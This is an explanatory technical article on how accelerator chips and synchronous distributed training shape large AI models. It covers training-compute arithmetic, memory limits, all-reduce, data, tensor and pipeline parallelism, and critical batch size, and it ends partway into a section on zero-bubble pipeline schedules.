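# How accelerator hardware and synchronous training shape progress in large AI models

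## What accelerators do and why one is not enough

An accelerator is a chip built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. The best-known examples are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell graphics processing units (GPUs). Google designs its own accelerator, the TPU, and Amazon designs the Trainium series. A frontier project, which aims to build the most capable models of its day, uses tens to hundreds of thousands of these chips, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research organisation Epoch AI. During training, the chips work in step on a single model and exchange results over very fast links.

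The engineering questions raised by this way of working are how many chips can cooperate on one model before communication between them cancels the gain, and whether equipment built for the largest models also suits small ones. The economic questions are how fast the supply of this equipment is growing, how much of AI's progress comes from that growth rather than from algorithmic progress (better methods and data, which lower the computation needed for a given capability), and who can develop frontier models as a result.

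### The arithmetic of a training step

A neural network is a long series of multiplications and additions whose outcome depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. A language model processes text as tokens, pieces about as long as a short word, and most of its training consists of predicting the next token.

Training proceeds in steps. In the forward pass, a batch of text runs through the network layer by layer, producing a prediction at every position and a single number, the loss, that measures how far off the predictions were. The backward pass works back through the layers from the loss to compute the gradient, which gives the direction in which each parameter should change to reduce the loss. In the update, an optimiser, which is a fixed procedure for turning gradients into changes, adjusts every parameter slightly. The next step starts from the new values.

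Engineers count this work in FLOP, floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A total in FLOP measures a job; FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a chip's speed. In a dense model, where every parameter takes part in processing every token, the count is simple. During the forward pass each parameter contributes one multiplication and one addition per token, so 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs twice that, because every matrix multiplication in the forward pass gives rise to two more. One yields the gradient for the layer's own parameters. The other yields the gradient for the layer's inputs, without which the calculation could not continue into the layer before. Together they add 4 FLOP, and so

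training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used this estimate. The chapter *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know* in Google DeepMind's online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* derives it in full.

The rule leaves out attention, the operation that lets each token draw on the other tokens in its context. Attention takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer. For typical proportions, the textbook estimates it at T/(8D) of the arithmetic for everything else, where T is the number of tokens in the context and D is the model's width, the count of numbers that represent one token inside the network. Llama 3 405B, a dense model that Meta released in 2024, has a width of 16,384. Its main training stage used contexts of about 8,000 tokens, so attention added roughly 6%. At the 131,072 tokens of a later stage, attention would take about as much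 arithmetic as everything else. The remaining operations, such as those that rescale each number separately, hardly matter. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, leave them out of their model of training because matrix multiplications dominate at widths around 10,000.

Many current models are mixture-of-experts models rather than dense ones. They contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. For these models, the rule holds when only the active parameters are counted, as Epoch AI's *Estimation* guide recommends. Active parameters can be a small fraction of the total. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for any one token.

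### Fast arithmetic and slower memory

How To Scale Your Model's *How to Think About TPUs* describes an accelerator as a core that specialises in matrix multiplication, attached to a stack of fast memory. That memory is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM. It holds the parameters and the intermediate results, and the numbers have to travel from it to the arithmetic units and back. Two times therefore matter for any calculation:

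- arithmetic time = FLOP to perform ÷ the chip's FLOP/s
- transfer time = bytes to move ÷ the memory's bytes per second

If the chip overlaps the two perfectly, the longer one sets the duration. With no overlap they add up, which at worst doubles it.

Nvidia's H100 chip, from 2022, is still the common unit of comparison. Nvidia's specifications list 3,958 trillion operations per second for 8-bit numbers, but that figure assumes sparsity, a regular pattern of zeros that lets the chip skip half the work. On ordinary dense matrices, the peak is half as high, about 2×10^15 FLOP/s. The memory delivers 3.35 terabytes per second, so the H100 can perform about 590 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte.

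An algorithm's arithmetic intensity is the number of FLOP it performs per byte it moves. On an H100 working in 8-bit numbers, memory speed limits any algorithm with an intensity below about 590, leaving the arithmetic units partly idle. Some very common operations have much lower intensities. Multiplying two long lists of 16-bit numbers item by item and adding up the products has an intensity of one half, according to How To Scale Your Model's *All About Rooflines*. At that intensity, the H100's memory could sustain less than 0.2% of the chip's peak 16-bit speed.

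Multiplying large matrices, by contrast, has an intensity that rises with size. Doubling the sides of two square matrices multiplies the arithmetic by eight but the data by only four. In a network layer, the parameters form one matrix and the tokens of the batch form the other, and a parameter fetched once from memory is used for every token. With 8-bit numbers, the layer does 2 FLOP per token for each byte of parameters, so about 300 tokens are enough to keep an H100's arithmetic units busy. With 16-bit numbers, the threshold is still about 300, because the chip runs at half the speed and each parameter takes up twice the space, and the two effects cancel.

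Training easily exceeds this threshold because thousands of tokens pass through the same matrix at once. Answering a user does not, because a model generates its reply one token at a time, and each new token requires a pass over all the active parameters. Peake's survey of current designs, *AI Chip Architectures*, reports that arithmetic intensity falls by orders of magnitude as a result. Operators recover part of this loss by processing many users' requests together. The same chip can run near its arithmetic limit in one job and near its memory limit in another, so its peak speed alone is a poor guide to its usefulness.

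### One large model on one chip

Meta trained Llama 3 405B, for example, on 15.6 trillion tokens. The model has 405 billion parameters, so the rule gives 6 × 405×10^9 × 15.6×10^12, or about 3.8×10^25 FLOP. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports the same total, and also reports that each H100 achieved between 380 and 430 trillion FLOP/s in practice, depending on the stage of training. At 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s, a single H100 would need 9.5×10^10 seconds, or about 3,000 years, to train the model.

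Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training work. Meta trained mainly with 16-bit numbers, for which the H100's dense peak is about 989 trillion FLOP/s, and achieved 38–43% utilisation. Measured against the 8-bit peak, the same speed would give half that utilisation, so a utilisation figure means little without the number format. Epoch AI gives 30–50% as typical of large training runs and attributes much of the shortfall to memory bottlenecks and network delays. Better software could narrow the gap, but even at 100% utilisation, a single H100 would take about 1,200 years to complete Meta's training run.

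Memory is a separate obstacle, and it appears before the first step has run. Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019), in *ZeRO*, a Microsoft paper on fitting large models into limited memory, itemised what training has to store for each parameter under the widely used Adam optimiser:

- 2 bytes for the parameter itself, as a 16-bit number
- 2 bytes for its gradient
- 4 bytes for a more precise 32-bit copy of the parameter, because small updates would vanish in 16-bit rounding
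- 8 bytes for two running averages that Adam keeps, one of the gradient and one of its square

At 16 bytes per parameter, a convention that *Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still follows, the training state of Llama 3 405B comes to about 6.5 terabytes. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so it would take 81 of them just to store that state. Newer chips carry more memory, but it would still take 23 of Nvidia's B300s, which hold 288 gigabytes each.

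Even this is a minimum, because the backward pass also needs the activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass, which can take up more memory than everything else. For GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019, Rajbhandari and colleagues counted 3 gigabytes of 16-bit parameters, 24 gigabytes of training state and another 60 gigabytes of activations for a batch of 32 texts of about a thousand tokens each. Discarding most activations and recomputing them during the backward pass cut the 60 gigabytes to about 8, but required 33% more computation.

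A model that needs more memory does not necessarily take longer to train. The table compares four models, assuming 15.6 trillion tokens, 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s per chip and 16 bytes per parameter for each. Only the row for Llama 3 405B describes a real training run. Kimi K3, in the last row, is made by the Chinese company Moonshot. Kimi (2026) describes it as the first open model to reach 2.8 trillion parameters, and the share of those parameters that is active comes from the *Kimi K3* model card.

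| Model | Active / total parameters | Time on one H100 | Training state | H100s needed to hold it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion / 8 billion | 59 years | 0.13 TB | 2 |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion / 405 billion | 3,000 years | 6.5 TB | 81 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion / 1.6 trillion | 360 years | 25.6 TB | 320 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion / 2.8 trillion | 770 years | 44.8 TB | 560 |

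Training the smallest model on one chip would take a lifetime, even though the model nearly fits in the chip's memory. DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs about an eighth of Llama 3 405B's arithmetic per token but four times its memory. The training times for the two mixture-of-experts models are probably underestimates, because such models tend to use the hardware less efficiently. In 100 matched comparisons of small models, *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) found that average utilisation fell from 35.7% with a single expert to 22.0% with 32, and that the 32-expert versions took a median of 1.69 times as many chip-hours.

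Even when a model fits in memory, training it can take too long. Rajbhandari and colleagues calculated in 2019 that their method could fit a trillion-parameter model onto 1,024 of the GPUs then available. They did not train one, because the run could have taken more than a year.

### Many chips in step

The 81 H100s with just enough memory to hold Llama 3 405B's training state would need 37 years to train it. Meta used up to 16,384, which would finish in about 67 days at the same speed per chip. The extra chips save time by making each training step faster. For most of the run, a step processed a batch of about 16 million tokens, which would take one H100 a little over a day if it had the memory. The full cluster takes about six seconds. The close to a million such steps can't run in parallel, because each starts from the parameters the previous one produced.

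Training is usually synchronous, meaning that every accelerator finishes its part of a step before any starts the next. Each chip or group of chips holds a replica, a full copy of the model, and computes a gradient from its own share of the text in the batch. The replicas must combine their gradients before the update. They do this through a collective operation, a communication in which every accelerator in a group must take part. An all-reduce is the collective operation that sums values from all the accelerators and gives each one the total.

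How long this takes depends on the speed of the links, which are much slower than a chip's own memory. In Meta's cluster, eight H100s shared a server, where Nvidia's NVLink connections carry up to 900 gigabytes per second for each chip, counting both directions. Accelerators joined by the fastest links, in one server or one rack, form a scale-up domain. A slower scale-out network connects these domains into a cluster. Meta's ran at 400 gigabits per second, or 50 gigabytes per second each way, compared with the 3,350 gigabytes per second that an H100 can read from its HBM.

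Clusters differ in their chips as well as their size, so analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* data set bases the conversion on peak dense 8-bit speed. Amazon's Trainium2 has about two thirds of the H100's speed, so *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) counts 1.5 Trainium2s as one H100-equivalent. The unit is convenient for adding up a company's or a country's chips, but it ignores memory and links. Epoch AI has since built a second index for running models that includes both, listed among its *AI chips* publications of November 2026.

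The links between chips matter more for training as the cluster grows. *Scale a model on TPUs*, a Google Cloud guide for engineers, describes the aim as increasing speed in proportion to the number of chips added. Adding chips shortens the computation but also adds communication, and once communication takes longer than computation, the model no longer scales well.

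## Data parallelism: many copies of the model, one shared update

Data parallelism trains many replicas at once, each on a different share of every batch. With 100 replicas and a batch of 4 million tokens, each replica computes the average gradient over its own 40,000 tokens. The all-reduce adds these gradients together, and dividing the total by 100 gives the average over the whole batch, because the shares are equal in size. Apart from rounding, this is the gradient a single chip would have computed from the whole batch. All the replicas then apply the same optimiser to this gradient, so they make the same update and begin the next step with identical parameters.

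In this basic form, replicas exchange only gradients, once per step. If a replica's share of the batch is too big for its memory, it can split the share into smaller microbatches, process them one at a time, add up the gradients as it goes, and join the all-reduce after the last one.

### Summing gradients around a ring

The replicas could send all their gradients to one machine for adding up, but that machine's link would have to carry N gradients in and N totals out, and the wait would grow with every chip added. Ring all-reduce spreads the load evenly. The N chips form a ring in which each sends only to its next neighbour, and each chip cuts its gradient into N equal pieces. The operation has two halves:

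1. **Reduce-scatter.** In each round, every chip passes one piece to its neighbour. The neighbour adds its own version of that piece and passes the sum on in the next round. After N−1 rounds, each chip holds one piece of the finished total.
2. **All-gather.** The finished pieces travel around the ring without further additions. After another N−1 rounds, every chip has all of them.

A chip sends 1/N of the gradient in each of these 2(N−1) rounds, so

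traffic per chip = 2(N−1)/N × gradient size.

Each chip sends 1.5 times the size of the gradient in a ring of four chips, and 1.998 times in a ring of a thousand. The traffic per chip stays below twice the size of the gradient, however many chips are in the ring.

No method that passes partial sums from chip to chip can do better, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue. For each number in the gradient, at least N−1 messages must be sent before any chip can know the total, because it depends on contributions from all N chips. The remaining N−1 chips then need at least one more message each. That makes at least 2(N−1) messages, or 2(N−1)/N per chip. Patarasuk and Yuan's *Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations* (2009) had already derived a tight lower bound on the traffic and proposed a ring algorithm that attains it. Networks whose switches do the adding are an exception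 and can roughly halve the data each chip has to receive.

Each round of the ring adds a small fixed delay, whatever the size of the piece, and the number of rounds grows with N. Very large groups therefore often use tree-shaped patterns, which need far fewer rounds.

### When communication catches up with computation

Consider a dense model of 8 billion parameters with 2-byte gradients and a batch of 4 million tokens. Each chip performs 4×10^14 useful FLOP/s, about what Meta achieved with its H100s, and sends 50 gigabytes per second. The gradient takes up 16 gigabytes, so for a large group

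- communication time ≈ 2 × 16 GB ÷ 50 GB/s = 0.64 s
- computing time = 6 × 8×10^9 × 4×10^6 ÷ (N × 4×10^14) = 480/N s

More chips shorten the computing but not the communication, and the two times are equal at 750 chips.

| Chips | Computing | All-reduce | Step without overlap | Step with overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 7.50 s | 0.63 s | 8.13 s | 7.50 s |
| 256 | 1.88 s | 0.64 s | 2.51 s | 1.88 s |
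| 500 | 0.96 s | 0.64 s | 1.60 s | 0.96 s |
| 750 | 0.64 s | 0.64 s | 1.28 s | 0.85 s |
| 1,500 | 0.32 s | 0.64 s | 0.96 s | 0.75 s |
| 3,000 | 0.16 s | 0.64 s | 0.80 s | 0.69 s |

Without overlap, 750 chips spend half their time on communication, and quadrupling their number shortens the step by only 38%. Overlap helps because the backward pass produces the last layer's gradient first, so the all-reduce for that layer can begin while the chip works back through the earlier ones. The all-reduce cannot overlap with the forward pass, because no gradients exist yet. The last column of the table assumes perfect overlap with the backward pass, which accounts for two thirds of the computing. Communication then adds no time to the step up to 500 chips. Beyond that it does, and even perfect overlap cannot bring the step below 0.64 seconds.

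In practice, overlapping communication with computation does not always save time. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) describes the training software of the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory. The team tried two overlap schemes and adopted neither, because they found that communication can slow the computations running beside it by more time than the overlap saves.

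Model size drops out of the comparison. A dense model twice as large needs twice the arithmetic and has twice the gradient, so with 2-byte gradients the crossover always lies at

N = 1.5 × tokens per batch × link speed ÷ chip speed.

In the example, each chip must process about 5,300 tokens per step for its computation to take as long as its all-reduce. This threshold falls with faster links and rises with faster chips.

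Mixture-of-experts models reach the crossover with fewer chips. Tao and colleagues point out that the gradient covers all the parameters, while the useful arithmetic involves only the active ones. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro's proportions (49 billion active out of 1.6 trillion), the crossover would fall from 750 chips to 23 if every chip held all the experts. Developers avoid this by placing different experts on different chips, which is called expert parallelism.

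### Sharing out the training state

The example does not yet account for memory. At 16 bytes per parameter, the training state of an 8-billion-parameter model takes up 128 gigabytes, which is more than an H100 holds. Each of the 750 replicas would also store an identical copy of it. ZeRO, a method from Rajbhandari and colleagues, removes this duplication by sharding the training state, which means storing a different slice on each chip.

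The mildest form runs the optimiser between the two halves of the all-reduce, as Erdil and Schneider-Joseph describe. After the reduce-scatter, each chip holds one finished piece of the gradient. It updates only the parameters that belong to that piece, and the all-gather then distributes new parameters instead of gradients. The traffic stays the same, but each chip now needs Adam's running averages and the 32-bit parameter copies only for its own slice. With N chips, the memory requirement per chip therefore falls from 16 bytes per parameter to 4 + 12/N. With 64 chips, the example needs 33.5 gigabytes per chip and fits easily.

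Fully sharded data parallelism (FSDP) also shards the parameters and gradients. This reduces the memory requirement to 16/N bytes per parameter, or 2 gigabytes per chip in the example, plus room for the layer in use. But the chips must gather each layer's parameters before its forward pass, discard them afterward, gather them again for the backward pass, and then reduce-scatter the gradient. These are three half-operations, compared with two in plain data parallelism, so traffic rises by 50% and communication in the example takes 0.96 seconds instead of 0.64. If the chips process their share of the batch in several microbatches, they gather the parameters again for each one.

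Tao and colleagues measured the effect on eight Nvidia B300 chips, using a mixture-of-experts model with 19 billion parameters, 3.2 billion of them active. They enlarged the batch from about 130,000 to 4.2 million tokens by adding microbatches. With full replicas, utilisation rose from 25.2% to 41.4%, because each step did more computation but still needed only one synchronisation. With FSDP, it rose only from 26.4% to 29.8%. When they increased the number of experts instead, full replicas ran out of memory at 64 experts, while FSDP still fit at 128 but ran more slowly. Each point is a single run on a single server, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the pattern matches the traffic calculation. Ai2 has moved its mixture-of-experts training to replicas with a sharded optimiser and keeps FSDP for dense models, in which every token uses every gathered parameter.

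### Asynchronous training and stale gradients

Synchronous training makes every chip wait for the slowest, and in the early 2010s many engineers considered that impractical. In *Large Scale Distributed Deep Networks*, Dean, Corrado and colleagues (2012) presented DistBelief, a Google system for training networks with billions of parameters on tens of thousands of ordinary processor cores. One of its methods, Downpour SGD, was asynchronous. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, trains a model in small steps using gradients from random samples of the data. A group of machines called parameter servers held the model. Each replica fetched the current parameters, computed a gradient from its own data, sent it to the servers and carried on. The servers applied each gradient on arrival, so no replica waited for another.

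Asynchronous training produces stale gradients. While one replica computes its gradient, others update the model, so the gradient is based on out-of-date parameters. The usual measure of staleness is the number of updates between reading the parameters and applying the gradient. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2016), in *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD*, recorded it in an asynchronous run with 40 workers on Inception, an image classifier with 18 layers. Gradients were 14.5 updates old on average for the top layer and 39 for the bottom layer, which means nearly all the other workers had changed the bottom layer in the meantime. The bottom layer's gradients are the most stale because the forward pass reads that layer first and the backward pass reaches it last.

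To find out how much harm this does, they trained a small network for recognising handwritten digits on deliberately old gradients. The best test error was 0.36% with fresh gradients, 0.47% with an average staleness of 20 updates, and 0.79% with 50. Training also became unstable above a staleness of about 15. They had to introduce the staleness gradually and lower the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Even then, some runs failed and had to be restarted from new random parameters.

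Waiting for every worker slows synchronous training. In runs with 100 workers, the 98th gradient arrived within two seconds in 80% of steps, but the last one did so in only 30%, and the longest wait was 310 seconds. Chen and colleagues added backup workers so that the servers could update the model as soon as enough gradients had arrived and discard the late ones. Discarding too many makes the average noisier, so training needs more steps. It took 137,500 steps with 50 gradients per step and 76,200 with 100. The researchers estimated that 100 machines would finish training soonest if each step waited for only the first 96 gradients.

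They then compared the two methods by training Inception with 53, 106 and 212 workers. Synchronous training with backups was about half a percentage point more accurate than asynchronous training with a similar number of workers. It took 3 hours longer with 53 workers, but 6 hours less with 106 and 18 hours less with 212. On PixelCNN, an image generator, asynchronous training with 8 or 16 workers did worse than training with a single worker. Synchronous training cut the time to reach a given loss from 40 hours to under 13, while the asynchronous runs never reached that loss.

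These were image models, small by current standards, and the two methods used different rules for setting the learning rate, so the margins would not carry over to language models. The trend is more informative, because staleness grows with the number of workers and the largest group showed the widest gap in training time. Synchronous training also computes the same update as a single very large chip would, so the result does not depend on which machine is fastest. *TensorFlow* (2016) describes a Google framework that its developers had designed for asynchronous training but had begun to try synchronously, with backup workers raising throughput by up to 15%. Synchronous all-reduce later became the norm for large language models, although there is renewed interest in letting distant replicas synchronise only occasionally.

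### How large a batch is worth using

A developer who adds replicas can give each one less text or enlarge the batch. Smaller shares soon reach the threshold of about 5,300 tokens per chip, so large clusters need large batches. But doubling the batch does not always make each update twice as good.

The gradient from a batch is an estimate of the true gradient, the one that all possible training text would give. In a small batch, chance dominates the estimate, and doubling the batch makes it much better. In a very large one, the estimate is already nearly exact, and doubling the batch mostly doubles the bill. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, proposed a formula for the turning point, which they called the gradient noise scale:

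B_noise ≈ tr(Σ) / |G|²

Here G is the true gradient, and tr(Σ) adds up the variances of its components from one training example to the next. Averaging over B examples divides the variance by B, so at B = B_noise the noise in the estimate is as large as the gradient itself. They approximated the loss near the current parameters by a quadratic function and chose the step length that lowers the expected loss the most. The improvement from one step is then

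improvement = greatest possible improvement ÷ (1 + B_noise/B).

For batches far below the noise scale, progress per step is proportional to batch size. At the noise scale, it is half of the maximum. Over a whole run, this leads to a trade-off between the number of steps S and the number of examples E that a model needs to reach a given loss:

(S/S_min − 1) × (E/E_min − 1) = 1

The critical batch size is E_min/S_min, the minimum amount of data divided by the minimum number of steps. A run at that size takes twice the minimum of each. Doubling the batch from there, with twice as many chips, saves only a quarter of the steps and uses 50% more data.

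On eight tasks, the noise scale predicted the largest useful batch to within an order of magnitude. These batches ranged from tens of thousands of images for an image classifier to millions of time steps for a system that played the video game Dota 2. The noise scale also grew during training. McCandlish and colleagues acknowledged that their derivation rested on "many unfounded assumptions". It assumes plain SGD, whereas language models usually train with Adam or a related optimiser, and the short formula requires the loss to curve equally in all directions.

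Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) replaced the formula with a direct measurement in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*. They started several training branches from each of a series of checkpoints of Ai2's open OLMo models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters. Each branch used a different batch size and trained on 2 billion more tokens, with the learning rate scaled in proportion to the square root of the batch size. They defined the critical batch size as the largest at which the loss stayed within 0.01 of the losses at smaller sizes.

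The critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents of 4,096 tokens each, or about 17 million tokens. The curves for the two models were similar. The noise scale, measured at checkpoints of the same models, underestimated the critical batch size by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model it did not follow the same trend. The 2018 formula is therefore an unreliable guide to the batch size of a language model, although its basic picture of diminishing returns still holds.

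If the useful batch is small early on and large later, a run can begin with a small batch and enlarge it. Merrill and colleagues trained the smaller model this way, doubling the batch from 1,024 documents to 2,048 after 168 billion tokens and to 4,096 after 503 billion. The run needed 43% fewer steps than one that stayed at 1,024, and ended with a loss of 2.543 against 2.549. A run with 4,096 documents from the start needed 75% fewer steps and ended at 2.551. The losses differ by less than the 0.01 that the branching method ignores as noise, and the run that stayed at 1,024 did slightly better than the others on standard test questions. The experiment shows that the larger batches did little damage, but not that increasing the batch gradually was better than starting large.

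### Data, not model size, sets the limit

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters to find out what makes the critical batch size grow. They defined it more strictly than the 2018 work did, as the largest batch at which training takes at most 20% more steps than it would if steps fell in exact proportion to batch size. When model and data grew together, the critical batch size rose with the 0.47th power of the number of parameters. When only the model grew, the exponent was 0.087, so the critical batch size barely changed. Training a model of fixed size on more data raised it about as much as scaling up both. The critical batch size grows roughly with the square root of the amount of data, so four times the data allows a batch twice as large.

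Schaipp (2026), in *How to Allocate Your Tokens?*, asked instead which batch size gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of data. The 2018 trade-off implies a batch of one example, which does not match experience with AdamW, a common variant of Adam. He fitted a law with separate terms for model size, batch size and number of steps to a large set of existing runs, and found that the best batch size grows with the 0.57th power of the amount of data. The law assumes that the best batch size does not depend on model size, which is consistent with earlier experiments. Published laws give exponents from 0.38 to 0.69, and the difference matters at scale. Extrapolated to the 15.6 trillion training tokens of Llama 3 405B, Schaipp's law gives a batch of about 20 million tokens, while a law DeepSeek published in 2024 gives about 100 million. Meta used about 16 million for most of the run.

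Choosing the wrong batch size often raises the loss only slightly. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) reports runs on 10.4 billion tokens in which the best achievable loss changed by no more than 0.004 between batches of 256,000 and 2 million tokens, as long as the learning rate changed too.

The older theory can also fail under some learning-rate schedules. Many developers now hold the rate constant for most of a run and lower it only at the end. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that during the constant phase, small batches need less data to reach a moderate loss, but large batches need less to reach a low loss. The 2018 formula rules this out, because in it a larger batch always needs more data. The runs used the same learning rate for every batch size, which may explain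 part of the result, since a small batch at a high constant rate keeps the model's weights fluctuating. Even so, the paper reaches the same practical conclusion as Merrill and colleagues, that the best batch size grows during training.

Training on repeated data favours smaller batches. Min (2026), in *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model repeatedly on the same billion tokens. The best batch held about 262,000 tokens, whereas two laws for single-pass training give 750,000 and 1.2 million for the same amount of computation. Min thinks the noise of small batches probably keeps the model from memorising its data. Even under a fixed deadline, a small batch on fewer GPUs could beat a large batch on more of them. Developers who run short of fresh text and repeat what they have may be able to use fewer replicas than the single-pass laws imply.

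### Why the batch caps the number of replicas

Each replica needs a large enough share of the batch to stay busy, so a limit on batch size also limits the number of replicas. With a batch of 17 million tokens, the level OLMo's critical batch size reached, the crossover in the worked example moves from 750 chips to about 3,150. Adding more chips would either leave them idle part of the time or require a larger batch that wastes data.

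The limit rises slowly as models grow. Developers often enlarge the model and the dataset together, and making each four times as large takes 16 times the computation. If the critical batch size grows with the square root of the amount of data, both it and the number of replicas only double. With one chip per replica and no faster chips, the run would take eight times as long.

Meta's run had too many chips for its batch size to rely on replicas alone. Its batch of 16 million tokens consisted of about 2,000 texts of 8,000 tokens, and the cluster had 16,384 chips, or about eight for every text. Even if each H100 could have held the whole model in memory, most would have had no text to process, so several chips had to share the work of each replica.

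## Splitting one model across accelerators

Engineers divide a replica among chips in four main ways. Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside each layer, and pipeline parallelism gives different layers to different chips. Expert parallelism distributes the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, and context parallelism splits the text. Large runs combine several of these with data parallelism, because each method becomes inefficient beyond some point.

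Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derived formulas for the traffic that most of these methods cause. The table below lists them. Each formula gives the total count of numbers received by the N chips sharing the work in one training step. In the formulas, b is the number of tokens in the batch, L is the number of layers, d is the model's width, f is the larger width inside a layer's feed-forward part, and i is an interleaving factor explained below. The last column applies the formulas to Llama 3 405B, which has 126 layers, with N = 8, i = 1 and a batch of 16 million tokens.

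| Method | What the chips exchange | Numbers received per step | Llama 3 405B, eight ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Gradients, once per step | 2 × parameters × (N−1) | 5.7 trillion |
| Tensor | Partial results, in every layer | 4bLd(N−1) for small N, about 8bL√(dfN) for large N | 925 trillion |
| Pipeline | Activations and their gradients, between stages | 2bd(iN−1) | 3.7 trillion |
| Expert | Tokens on their way to experts, in every layer | 2bd(L−1)(N−1)/N | No experts |

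Tensor parallelism moves about 250 times as much data as pipeline parallelism here, because its chips communicate in every layer instead of only at the seven boundaries between pipeline stages. Data-parallel traffic depends on the number of parameters and not on the batch size, while traffic for the other three methods grows in proportion to the batch.

### Tensor parallelism

The feed-forward part of a layer multiplies each token's numbers by one matrix, applies a simple function to each resulting number, and multiplies the results by a second matrix. With eight-way tensor parallelism, each chip holds an eighth of the first matrix's columns and the matching eighth of the second matrix's rows. A chip can process a token through both slices without data from the other chips, but its output is only a partial sum, so an all-reduce adds the eight outputs to get the full result. Attention splits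 in much the same way, because its many "heads" work independently until a final matrix combines them.

*Generalized Tensor Parallelism* (Fan, Narayanan and colleagues, Nvidia, 2026) counts one all-reduce in the forward pass and one in the backward pass for each such block. A layer with an attention block and a feed-forward block therefore needs four all-reduces. The table's formula treats the two blocks as one, so the real traffic is about twice what the formula gives.

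When Llama 3 405B is split eight ways, each chip sends about 29 megabytes for every token. Each chip's share of the arithmetic takes 0.76 milliseconds per token at 4×10^14 FLOP/s. Sending the data takes 0.06 milliseconds over the NVLink connections inside Meta's servers, but 0.58 milliseconds over the network between servers. Splitting the model 16 ways would halve each chip's arithmetic and leave its traffic almost unchanged, so communication would take about twice as long relative to arithmetic.

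The chips can't easily hide this delay, because the next calculation needs the finished sum. They could cut the multiplication into pieces and send each result as soon as it is ready, but smaller multiplications have a lower arithmetic intensity. Splitting a matrix too many ways also lowers arithmetic intensity, and would do so even if communication were instant. Developers therefore rarely extend tensor parallelism beyond one scale-up domain.

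### Pipeline parallelism

In a pipeline, each chip or group of chips holds a stage, which is a run of consecutive layers. It receives activations from the previous stage, processes them and passes the results to the next. In the backward pass, gradients travel the other way. Only d numbers per token cross each boundary in each direction, so pipelines work well over slower links.

Splitting a model into pipeline stages leaves accelerators idle for part of the time, which is known as the pipeline bubble. If the whole batch went through 16 stages in one piece, only one stage would work at a time, and each would be idle 94% of the time. Developers therefore cut each replica's share of the batch into microbatches, so that the first stage can start on the second microbatch while the second stage works on the first.

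Suppose there are P stages and m microbatches, and a stage needs one time slot per microbatch. The last stage waits P−1 slots for its first microbatch and then works for m slots. The backward pass has the same pattern in reverse. Its slots are longer, but the proportions are the same, and every stage has the same amount of work. Each stage is therefore busy for m out of every P−1+m slots, and

idle fraction = (P−1) / (P−1+m).

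With 16 stages, the chips are idle 48% of the time with 16 microbatches and 19% with 64.

Interleaving reduces the idle time further by giving each chip several separate groups of layers instead of one continuous run. With 16 chips and fourfold interleaving, the first chip might hold groups 1, 17, 33 and 49 out of 64, and each microbatch passes through all the chips four times. Each slot is a quarter as long, so the initial wait of 15 slots also takes a quarter of the time. In the formula, m becomes 4m, and with 64 microbatches the idle fraction falls to 15/271, or about 5.5%. However, interleaving roughly quadruples the pipeline traffic.

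Meta's training run allows a rough check of the formula. Each replica had 16 stages and received 32 texts per step when the run used 8,192 chips, but 16 when it used 16,384. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* describes removing one layer from the first stage and one from the last to balance the load, which left the first group with only the embedding, the table that converts tokens into numbers. That implies one layer per group and eightfold interleaving. If each text was one microbatch, the idle fraction rose from 5.5% to 10.5%, which would slow each chip by about 5%. The measured speed per chip fell by 7%, from 430 to 400 trillion FLOP/s, and Meta attributes the drop to the smaller batch per replica.

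The formula also shows why pipelines stop scaling. More stages need more microbatches, but the batch they are cut from has a limited useful size. Making the microbatches smaller doesn't solve this, because each additional one requires another pass over the parameters in memory. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) tested many layouts for mixture-of-experts models of 700 million to 18 billion parameters. Utilisation varied by a factor of up to 3.1, and the number of microbatches per stage explained almost all of the variation. Utilisation fell sharply as that number approached one, and levelled off once it reached about four. Idle time alone can account for at most a factor of two over that range, so layouts with few microbatches probably lose time in other ways. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, recommends considering training without a pipeline when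 memory is plentiful and the batch is small.

#### Zero-bubble schedules

A layer's backward pass involves two multiplications, one for the gradient of the layer's inputs and one for the gradient of its parameters. The previous stage needs only the input gradient, so zero-bubble schedules compute that immediately and leave the parameter gradient for when the chip would otherwise be idle.

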